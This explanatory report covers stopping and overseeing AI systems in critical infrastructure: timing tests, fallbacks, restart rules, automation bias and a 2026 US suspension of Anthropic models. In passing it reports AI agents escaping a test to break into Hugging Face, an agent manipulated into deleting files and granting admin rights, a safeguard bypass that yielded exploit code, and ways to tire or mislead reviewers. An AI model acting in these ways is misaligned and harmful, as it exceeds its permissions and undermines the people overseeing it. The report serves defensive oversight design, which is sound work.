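Revoking an agent's credentials works only if it covers every copy. The agent may have passed its permissions to sub-agents, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework in which revoking one credential also cancels all those derived from it. Some systems check a digital key only at login, so a revoked agent can continue in a session that is already open. An operator should test for this. It should also give each agent its own account, because staff may hesitate to revoke an account that an agent shares with the payroll program.

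Machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, which cuts power only once the machine has stopped. Even on an escalator, an abrupt stop can injure riders. Pumps, trading positions and mobile masts all need a controlled stop where time allows.

### The timing test

A stop is fast enough if it meets the first of these conditions, and a fallback if it meets the second:

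- detection + decision + execution < time to harm
- time to start the fallback < time the service can last without it

Both conditions can change during the day. Suppose a water utility has removed its older automation, and its staff need four hours to reach the pumps and start them by hand. A tank that lasts six hours at average demand gives them enough time. But if demand doubles at the morning peak, the tank lasts only three hours, and the town runs out of water an hour before the pumps start. An operator should plan for the worst hour of the day and the slowest times from its own tests.

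In the mobile network example, suppose the agent starts applying a rule that blocks emergency calls, changing one site every 10 seconds. The monitoring system takes 120 seconds to raise a clear alarm, the person on shift takes 180 seconds to decide, and freezing the agent takes 20 seconds. By then 320 seconds have passed and the agent has changed 32 sites. Rolling back the settings takes another 600 seconds, so the fault lasts 920 seconds, or just over 15 minutes.

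The company could make the agent pause after every five sites, but the benefit depends on what ends the pause. If the pause ends automatically after 60 seconds, the agent continues while the person is still deciding, and reaches 15 sites. If it ends only when a separate system has checked calls at the changed sites, the agent stays at five, even if the person takes an hour to decide.

In the table, a site-minute is one site without emergency-call service for one minute, and all sites are assumed to recover together when the rollback ends.

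| Arrangement | Sites changed | Old settings back after | Site-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 32 | 920 seconds | 403 |
| Hold that ends after 60 seconds | 15 | 920 seconds | 195 |
| Hold until a check succeeds | 5 | 920 seconds | 74 |
| The same, with an automatic freeze and rollback | 5 | 740 seconds | 59 |

A hold that depends on a check prevents about four-fifths of the lost service. Removing the person's decision from the sequence then prevents only a fifth of the remaining loss, because the rollback now accounts for most of the delay. The company should next spend its money on shortening the rollback, since cutting it from 600 seconds to 60 would reduce the loss in the last row to about 14 site-minutes.

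The hold makes the agent slower. If each check takes 120 seconds, changing 5,000 sites takes about 47 hours instead of 14. The delay matters little for settings that save energy, but it is too long for relieving congestion during a football match.

Even the last arrangement fails the timing test if someone needs an ambulance in the first minute. When an operator cannot make the stop fast enough, it has to increase the time before harm occurs. The network company does this by spacing its first sites widely, and the bank does it by queuing payments.

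### When an automatic trigger beats a person

An automatic trigger acts without waiting for a human decision. This partly closes the "speed-oversight gap" described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure.

Sharma and Pursiainen's division of control between people and AI also helps with designing a stop. They accept fully automatic operation for tasks where people are physically too slow, such as balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds, provided the system has predefined limits and a fallback. They want a human on the loop during steady running, and a human in the loop when restoring service after a failure, because a mistake then could do major harm. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works only within them. One system may have to switch between these arrangements. Under this scheme, a machine may stop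 the AI, but a person should approve its return to service.

An automatic trigger is better than a person when a person couldn't decide in time, or when a needless stop does little harm compared with a late one. Operators can estimate whether the second condition is met. In the earlier example of a pumping station's monitor, only about one alarm in eleven was true. At that rate, an automatic stop is worthwhile if acting at once on a true alarm prevents more than ten times the harm a needless stop causes. Freezing the network agent easily meets this condition, because the masts keep working. Stopping all of a bank's payments probably doesn't, though stopping payments to one suspicious recipient might.

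The trigger can also restrict the system in stages. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which applies operations research to AI systems, describes a scheme in which breaching a hard limit narrows what the system may do. If breaches persist, the system returns to a cautious policy, and if a high-risk state lasts, a person must authorise each action. The designers set the thresholds by weighing missed faults against false alarms, delay and the reviewers' workload.

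Some faults give a short warning. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If the network agent takes a step every 10 seconds, that gives an average of 37 seconds of warning. That is enough time for an automatic freeze, which takes 20 seconds, but not for a person who takes 180 seconds to decide.

People can also explain away a correct alarm. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. But a machine can act only on what it measures. No instrument can detect that an intelligence summary has left out the most important report, so a person has to decide whether to suspend the model that wrote it.

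Designers have to choose what happens when the monitor fails. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a train driver who ran over a warning detonator had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A network company can apply the same principle by letting the agent's permission to act expire unless an independent monitor renews it every minute. If the monitor fails, the agent freezes instead of running unwatched. This design is suitable only where freezing is safe, so it would be a poor way to control the power to a pump.

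AGENTSAFE assigns monitoring to "guardian agents" that run alongside the main agent and do not depend on its reports. They can check for more kinds of problems than a fixed limit can. But if the guardian uses the same model as the main agent, both may misread the same situation, so the operator still needs a few fixed limits that no AI can change.

Attackers may try to disable a stop or use it themselves. In 2017, investigators found malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant after the malware accidentally shut the plant down. Perez also describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The system that carries out a stop should therefore verify the sender's identity without relying on the agent.

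### Finishing or reversing what the AI has begun

An AI system usually leaves some work unfinished when it stops. Staff can cancel actions that are still in a queue. For an action in progress, they need to know whether it is safer to finish or undo it. Suppose the network agent has changed a mast's signal strength but not yet its antenna angle. Nobody has tested that combination, so the mast should either complete both changes or reverse both. A bank's agent may have bought shares but not yet made the second trade that limits the risk of holding them. A trader may have to make that trade after stopping the agent.

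Staff can do this only if they know what the agent had started. The agent's program should record each action before carrying it out, together with the instruction that would reverse it, in a log the agent cannot change. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on the safety of large groups of agents, recommends tracking every task an agent has started or delegated, so that a stop can apply to those tasks too.

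For actions that cannot be reversed, Perez proposes a law requiring a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, except where delay would be dangerous. The bank's payment queue provides such a delay, as does keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. Operators can introduce these delays without waiting for a law.

A stopped system also has to stay safe. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked a freight train full of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes could not hold it without the air brakes, which depended on a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters switched it off, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Designers of a stop for an AI system should list what keeps the equipment safe afterwards,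 such as air pressure, battery power or a person's attention, and check that the stop does not remove it.

### Who may restart, and on what evidence

No AI law or standard in Perez's survey of forty instruments specifies who may authorise a stopped system to return to service, or on what evidence. Aviation has a better model. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before anyone had established their cause. It lifted the order in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly. The regulator had set no return date in advance. It based the return on evidence that the corrections had removed the danger, not on completion of the accident investigation.

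An operator can write similar rules for itself. Any trained person on shift should be able to stop the AI, but a restart should need the agreement of a named engineer and of the manager responsible for the service. The supplier can provide evidence but should not make the decision. Before agreeing, the engineer and manager should have:

- the cause of the fault, or proof that the AI no longer has the capability that did the damage;
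- a replay of the incident on a test system, in which the corrected version behaves properly;
- a complete list of the actions that were under way, with the outcome of each;
- a fresh test of the stop and the fallback.

The AI should restart with tighter limits, at a quiet hour, and with a person approving its first actions. It should also get new credentials. NVIDIA's OpenShell, software that runs agents in a closed environment, issues new credentials at each restart and cancels the old ones, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

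Strict restart rules can discourage staff from stopping the AI, because stopping it over a doubtful alarm could mean two weeks of paperwork. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends a safe procedure for resuming work after an unwarranted interruption. For example, the shift supervisor could restart the AI without anyone else's approval if a second instrument shows that a broken sensor caused the alarm. If the same false alarm returns, an engineer should deal with it before the next restart.

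### A drill at peak load

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for any shutdown of their AI tools. Until a plan has been tested, nobody can be sure it will work. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend substantial investment in exercises and simulation-based training, partly because stress and too much information impair people's judgment in a crisis.

The fallback needs a target before anyone can test it. Perez suggests a defined minimum instead of normal service, such as enough water for essential use or the ability to authorise basic payments. In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), if the AI managing a power grid stops, the fallback rotates power cuts and exempts clinics and lifts. Traffic lights go back to fixed timings, with a turn for pedestrians in every phase. The paper recommends that operators validate these fallbacks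 through drills and simulation before using the AI. It also shows that capping how unevenly power cuts fall keeps the inequality within a known limit while the fallback is running, though this does not guarantee that there is enough power.

The hardest useful drill stops the AI at peak load without warning the shift:

1. Prepare. Test the fallback in simulation, then in announced drills at quiet times. Choose one district or one trading desk, set the conditions for ending the drill early, and tell a safety observer and any outside body that has to know.
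2. Trigger the stop. If the organisers switch the AI off themselves, they test only the fallback. To test detection and decision as well, they should feed a harmless false reading into the monitoring system and wait for the shift to respond.
3. Run on the fallback through at least one change of shift. Staff can improvise for half an hour, but the next shift needs instructions that work.
4. Measure. Record the times for detection, decision, execution and starting the fallback, the lowest level of service, and any action by the AI that nobody could account for.
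5. Restore the AI under the normal restart rules, and put the slowest times into the timing test.

An unannounced drill is risky, especially for emergency calls, so a network company should use test calls and keep the old settings ready. If a company considers even a small drill too dangerous, it has reason to doubt that it could survive the same stop if it happened by accident.

A few successful drills prove even less than Optus's 15 successful upgrades did. Four successes in a row are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 53%. Full drills are too disruptive to run every week, but the switch alone can be tested that often. After 52 successful tests in a row, the upper limit on the switch's failure rate would fall to about 6%. AGENTSAFE turns interruptibility into formal service levels, and an operator could write one into its purchase contract, such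 as a maximum number of seconds between the order to stop and the system's last action.

### Signs of a stop that exists only on paper

An auditor can often recognise an unusable stop without running a drill:

- Nobody knows when staff last stopped the live system, or how long it took.
- The stop is an instruction to the AI, or runs through the same program as the AI.
- The fallback needs the login system, data or network that failed with the AI.
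- Staff cannot list the agent's accounts and sub-agents.
- The fallback instructions describe the plant as it was before its last extension.
- Every drill took place on a quiet morning, with notice.
- The plan assumes more trained people than are on the night shift.
- Nobody has written down who may restart the system.

The shortage of trained people may get worse. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if employers assume permanent automation is close, training and career pipelines could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. An operator can gauge its own shortage by counting the employees who have run the service by hand in the past year.

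### The objection that kill switches do not contain incidents

Smith (2026) argues in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that kill switches are obsolete but containment is still possible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more cautiously that kill switches may not be effective against agents that work in novel situations. It adds that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after irreversible actions.

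Perez's figures seem to support the objection. He used two AI models from rival laboratories to classify incidents from a public database of harm caused by AI. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical switch inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and service providers.

However, the database collects publicly reported harm and near-harm, and a switch that works in time often leaves nothing to report, so the database cannot show how often switches succeed. Perez also found that where a stop was possible but missing, the reason was mostly that nobody had the legal authority in cases of false information and economic harm, and mostly that nobody had built the means to stop the system in cases of physical harm and AI agents. This is a reason to build better switches in the four sectors.

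The objectors are right that an off switch is not enough. An operator also needs separate limits on what the AI can do. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no access to an off switch and did not know where the agents came from, but it could block what reached its systems, and it stopped them with its own defences. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days later. Limits on pump speeds or trades likewise contain the damage until someone stops the AI, but people still have to find the cause and restore the old settings.

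### Keeping the way back open

In a Carnegie study of 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues also argue that a fallback becomes harder to build the longer an operator waits. They compare the spread of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want companies and governments to add protective measures now, while investment in AI has enough momentum to cover the cost. They argue that once AI is built into infrastructure, fixing problems or changing course could become prohibitively expensive.

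This is a forecast, but the reasoning applies to fallbacks. An operator can switch off an AI system in seconds, but replacing a scrapped controller may take months, and training an experienced engineer takes years. Decisions to scrap equipment or stop training engineers therefore need more caution than the decision to switch the AI on. Before each one, the operator should estimate how long it would take to reverse and what would keep the service running in the meantime.

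Older controls kept as a fallback need spare parts, security updates and people who know how to use them, and a neglected controller can give attackers a way in. A utility could reasonably retire its older automation once it has another working fallback. It should first test the replacement in both summer and winter, because a fallback that works in a dry July may fail when frozen pipes begin to burst.

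## Whether the people in charge can use their authority

A person with a working stop button and a tested fallback still has to notice that something is wrong, believe it and act in time. Experiments since the 1940s give reason to doubt that people do this reliably when a machine does most of the work. Recent studies of AI agents, most of them small, raise the same doubt.

### The alarms that failed in August 2003

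On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company whose control-room alarm program had stalled without anyone noticing. The program was ordinary software, not AI. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence of events.

Control room staff received their last alarm at 14:14. After that, an empty alarm list could mean either that the grid was healthy or that the alarms were broken, and they assumed the grid was healthy. The main server failed at 14:41 and passed the stalled program to its backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to the company's IT staff, who did not tell the control room. The IT staff finished restarting the main server at 15:08. Their checks showed every program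 running, so they thought they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines. A neighbouring company had phoned about an earlier fault on a shared line, but a FirstEnergy employee dismissed the report. The control room first told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42. By then, control-room staff did not want a full restart because it would have left them with even fewer tools until it finished. The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00.

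FirstEnergy's staff had the authority to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Investigators concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout, which interrupted 61,800 megawatts. But staff did not know about the line failures and "took no action", according to the official findings quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

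The people who supervise an AI system could be in the same position. Freezing the AI when its monitor fails might not help if the monitor still appears to work, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did after the restart. Anyone who restarts a monitor should therefore ask the control room whether a test alarm has arrived. A rule should also require staff to check an independent source when an outsider reports something odd.

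### Watching and taking over

In the classic experiment on vigilance, carried out in the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked servicemen to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

Reliable automation is harder for people to monitor. In a 1993 experiment, volunteers who were not pilots did several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a later review that found the same pattern across many studies. The supervisors of an AI system that has worked well for months may therefore need more checks, because they have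 had little reason to stay alert.

Taking over from an AI can also be difficult. In a simulator study, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when asked to do so in a non-urgent situation. Their task was easier than it would be for most control-room staff, because they received a clear request and already knew how to drive. A water engineer may first have to work out what the AI's actions were meant to achieve.

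### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People act on wrong advice from a machine, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Most experiments measure only the first kind.

The largest experiment on national security decisions used lay participants. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten scenarios, with seven or ten seconds to decide in each. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and described as either thoroughly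 tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The figures include people who switched to a correct answer, so they measure reliance on AI rather than the rate of error. The result for people with the most background is also based on few participants, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

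In a follow-up, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. When the AI was wrong and participants could see enough to check it, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3% of answers, against 18.2% for the survey group, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Military education may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were also trainees, and none of their decisions had real consequences.

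Participants also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analysed, and the cadets did no better than the public. Some may have trusted their own first answer instead. Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. Training that teaches staff only to distrust AI could therefore cause harm too.

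Studies of working professionals give mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether more than a quarter of the cells in tissue samples were cancerous. In 560 assessments with AI support, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment 38 times (about 7%), and right advice corrected a mistaken one 29 times. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, tested about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair.

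*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps explain the difference. Of the 13 studies it compared, nine found automation bias, and five of those recruited online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found none all gave experts tasks that matched their work. Results from lay participants may therefore overstate automation bias in an experienced grid engineer. They may apply better to a new employee who approves an AI's actions in a field she has never worked in.

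### People who check AI agents

Supervising an agent involves many small decisions, most of which are harmless to approve. The largest test of whether people catch the dangerous ones is in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its programming agent and replaced one request for permission in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Tiredness explains only part of the failure, because the refusal rate was about 17% even early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to promote an automatic alternative to human approval, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

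In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Participants asked an agent to write short programs, some of which contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's assurance that she has checked something is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

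A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Skill in the subject also seemed to help, since self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so an operator should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, such as pumps or payments, rather than for how often they use AI.

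A better display can help people spot an AI agent's mistakes faster without making their judgements much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from an agent that uses a web browser. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% instead of 73%. People who wrongly approved an answer were more confident, scoring 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers warn that lists and summaries of an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

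Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A bank would repeat the second mistake if it asked staff to approve a line of code instead of showing them the recipient, the amount and whether they could get the money back.

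### The arithmetic of alerts

Operators can have an automatic monitor flag suspicious actions so that staff have fewer to review. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten (0.1%) are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff then receive 9.5 true alerts and about 200 false ones on an average day. Fewer than 5% of the 209 alerts are real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each takes more than 17 hours.

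| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of review | Harmful actions the monitor misses each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 209 | 4.5% | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| The AI takes 2,000 actions a day | 42 | 4.5% | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Fixed limits make 8,000 of the actions safe, and the monitor ignores those | 49 | 19% | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| The monitor catches 99% of harmful actions | 210 | 4.7% | 17.5 | 0.1 |
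| The monitor wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless actions | 29 | 32% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the AI acts less often, staff have less work, but each alert is just as likely to be false. Cutting false alarms reduces both the workload and the share of alerts that are false. A higher catch rate hardly affects the workload, but the monitor then misses a harmful action about once every ten days instead of once every two.

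If the bank's agent works only during an eight-hour day, 17.4 hours of review requires at least three people, without allowing for breaks. A mobile network runs day and night, so one reviewer on duty at a time could be enough, though covering every shift takes about five employees. But if alerts arrive at random, the average alert will wait nearly seven minutes for the reviewer, and she will decide about 12 minutes after it arrived. That delay is acceptable if the action waits for her approval, but if the agent acts first, the damage may be complete before she opens the alert.

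Five minutes may also be too short. In the programming experiment, people who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the whole task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. At ten minutes per alert, the daily total rises to almost 35 hours.

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers judge every alert correctly. If they recognised only 13.6% of the real ones, as in Anthropic's test, they would stop 1.3 of the ten harmful actions each day. Improving the monitor's catch rate from 95% to 99% would barely change that figure. Reviewers are probably more careful with actions a monitor has already marked as suspicious, but an operator should measure whether they are before it buys a better monitor.

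Sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires with each request, although it did not test real reviewers. Attackers could also tire reviewers deliberately or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The Consensus also lists alternatives to approving every action, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible steps. Anthropic's usage figures give some support for reviewing plans, since its users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those requests are harmless, so the gap does not prove that people review plans better.

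### Remedies and the evidence for them

Rotating staff is an old response to the decline in vigilance. EU aviation security rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. With the same pattern, each employee could review alerts for just over five hours in an eight-hour shift, so the bank in the example would need four reviewers instead of three. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks and having them alternate between doing the same task with and without AI. When people oversee agents, a limit on the number of decisions might work better than a time limit, because the performance of Anthropic's testers declined after 50 requests. Rotation would not help with the dangerous commands that testers approved while they were still fresh.

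People also overlook things they rarely see, a problem that planted errors address. In a 2005 experiment, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into real bags to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting errors in an agent's output for the same reasons. In the alert example, ten planted errors a day would take about 50 extra minutes to review and would double the share of alerts that staff should reject, to about 9%. If staff caught 54 of the 60 errors planted over six days, their true catch rate would probably lie between 80% and 96%. The operator should change only what the reviewer sees, so that a planted error cannot take effect even if someone approves it.

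Evidence from pilots and doctors supports manual practice. In a 2014 study, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures without help. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study could not rule out other causes, such as a change in patients. Practice should therefore include diagnosing problems as well as operating the controls, and staff need it regularly between full drills. A water utility could have each shift plan the pumping by hand once a month and compare its plan with the AI's.

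Showing people the evidence before the AI's answer makes them form their own view. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. In one of these experiments, lay participants recruited online liked the most effective designs least, so staff may try to bypass them. Showing an explanation alongside the answer protects less well. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which visual explanations did not prevent biased AI advice from making clinicians less accurate. Explanations help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem.

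The order may matter less for skilled staff. *AI Consilium* also reports a 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion first or second. On major questions, an analyst could still write down her own judgment before reading the model's, which would also help her explain the basis for her judgment, as ICD 203 requires. Doing this for hundreds of routine reports a day would use up most of the time the AI saves.

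Adding a second reviewer does not reliably reduce errors. In flight-simulation experiments published in 2000 and 2001, two-person crews made about as many automation errors as individuals, first among students and then among professional pilots. Reviewers in the programming study missed about 60% of hidden defects, and two such reviewers would both miss only about 37% if they worked independently. But two people who look at the same screen can make the same mistake, or each can rely on the other. Like the intelligence analyst's second reader, the second reviewer therefore needs different evidence and should not know what the first decided. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that nobody should review work whose approval benefits them, which would exclude a trader whose bonus depends on the agent's profits.

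Protection for staff who stop a system wrongly but in good faith has the least direct evidence. The case for it rests on the ratio of false alerts to real ones. Someone who followed the company's procedure perfectly and stopped the AI at every alert would still make 21 unnecessary stops for each necessary one. If the company punishes the unnecessary stops, staff will learn to wait. The investigators of the 2003 blackout recommended that people who cut off customers under approved guidelines be protected from lawsuits and retaliation. They also wanted regulators to say publicly that such a decision was not a sign of failure.

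That protection should not remove all responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and in a 2000 experiment, students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. An operator could promise in writing not to discipline staff for a stop they honestly believed was necessary, given the information they had. It should still review the decision with them, and review decisions not to stop in the same way, because otherwise doing nothing remains the safer choice for their careers.

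### Whether oversight duties improve safety or move blame

Critics argue that legally requiring human oversight can make a dangerous system look acceptable. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do most of what these policies require, and that the policies let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for faulty systems. The EU Policy Lab concluded from its experiment that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

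Blame can pass from the supplier to the operator, and from the operator to its employee. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the employee's position a "moral crumple zone", because the employee absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. For example, in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC called FirstEnergy's control-room staff "complicit" in the alarm failure because they did not recognise it for more than 90 minutes. NERC had some grounds for this, since several callers had given the staff clues, but the IT staff had known about the server failures for most of that time.

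Supporters reply that people notice things that an algorithm was never built to consider. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found human judgment indispensable in lending decisions, particularly ambiguous ones. The West Point results suggest that suitable people can resist bad advice better than the public does. An oversight duty also helps safety staff argue for funding. Without one, a manager under pressure to cut costs can remove the night-shift reviewer because nothing has gone wrong lately. A well-written duty also covers more than the employee. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires suppliers to design systems that people can actually oversee.

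There is little direct evidence on whether such laws reduce accidents, partly because the broadest of them are so new. On the experimental evidence, critics have the stronger case against any duty that an operator can meet simply by assigning someone to watch. The experiments do not show that oversight is useless, since skill, workload and the order of information all seem to affect how well people do it. A regulator could therefore ask for results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at the end of a shift and the number of alerts each handles. A company whose reviewers catch 14% of planted errors should not be able to cite their approval as a safeguard or blame them for the errors they miss.

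## When a supplier or a government stops the system

An operator that rents a hosted AI model can lose access to it even when its own staff and equipment are working perfectly. The supplier can withdraw the model or suspend the operator's account. The cloud company that owns the servers, often a different business, can do the same, and a government can order either company to stop service. In 2026, operators lost access to Anthropic's models because of two disputes between the company and the US government, though the operators had done nothing wrong.

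### The June withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring access by any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

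The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their method made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

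Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter itself. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Customers could not have told from these accounts how soon access would return.

Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, including organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. But the exemption was for "certain trusted partners" and did not mention Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), so a utility that used the public model still had to wait. The government lifted the controls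 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. For customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it promised only that access would return as quickly as possible.

Fable 5 behaved differently after its return. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so an agent built on Fable 5 could receive some of its instructions from a model that its operator had never tested with it. Operators should repeat their tests after such an interruption, even if the model's name is the same.

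The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a company that it now needs an export licence. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible, though the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but the order covered every foreign national. It is also doubtful that answering a prompt "releases" a model's technology, because the user never sees the model's internal numbers. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk. One company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Operators can't rely on a court to restore a service they need immediately.

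### Anthropic and the Pentagon

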